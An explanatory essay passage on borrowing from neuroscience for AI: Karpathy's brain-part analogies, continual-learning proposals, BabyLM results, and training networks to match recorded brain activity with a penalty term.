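These gaps can be read as a list of missing brain parts. In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy compares the transformer to a piece of cortex, because the transformer can learn patterns in almost any kind of data, and compares a model's written reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex. He sees no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, or to the amygdala and other old structures involved in emotion and instinct. BabyLM offers modest support for borrowing from people. A participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* in 2025 thought the results so far showed some benefit from imitating patterns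 of human language acquisition.

Karpathy expects engineers to arrive at many of evolution's tricks by other means, and he doesn't conclude that they should build an artificial hippocampus. His example is models that save work by attending to only part of a long text. When he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading digits, techniques from the following 33 years halved its errors, but further gains needed more data and longer training. He concludes that no single part is missing and that progress comes from improving everything at once.

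Patel proposes that a model could learn continually by deciding when to retrain itself on what it had seen, with reinforcement learning rewarding it if this helped with later problems. He says he doesn't know whether this would work, and that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, reportedly works badly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks that better use of memory and the context window could imitate much of continual learning, and that the more important gap is in how much data models need.

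The engineering approach has the better record so far. The winners of BabyLM mostly succeeded by changing the network and its training objective, and Sutton's fix for forgetting modifies backpropagation. He takes inspiration from animals but doesn't require a machine to work as they do. Still, nobody has closed the gap in data between models and children, and children are the only proof that it can be closed, so engineers who run out of ideas would have good reason to study how children learn.

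### Training on recorded brain activity

A network could also be trained to match recordings of brain activity, an approach between imitating what people write and copying their brains' wiring. Text shows only the result of someone's thinking, whereas a recording contains some information about how the brain reached it. The network doesn't need the brain's wiring, because gradient descent can find another way to reproduce the activity.

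The usual method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + λ × D,

where D measures how far the network's activity differs from the brain's, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose that two networks both have a task loss of 0.30, but D is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other. With λ at 0.1, their total losses are 0.35 and 0.32, so training favours the one that is more like the brain. The recordings help to choose between solutions that do the task equally well.

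In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues tried this with vision. They showed photographs to mice, recorded thousands of neurons, and measured which images produced similar activity. They then trained image classifiers, penalizing them when they represented the similarity between images differently from the mouse neurons. These classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones on noisy images and about as accurate on clean ones. This suggests that brain data can make a network more robust, but it doesn't show that such data can train a network to reason.

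Collecting enough brain recordings from people would be very difficult. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read all the text that Llama 3 trained on, so recordings could accompany only a tiny fraction of it. Scanners that work from outside the skull also blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons.

The recordings may add little even where they are easy to get. The networks that Yamins and DiCarlo studied came to resemble the visual cortex just by learning to recognise objects. Brain data would be more valuable for abilities that ordinary training doesn't produce, such as learning a new skill from a few examples. But a recording of an adult looking at pictures mostly shows what the brain has already learned. To find out how it learns so quickly, researchers would have to follow the same neurons while the person or animal was learning, and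 preferably measure how the synapses changed.
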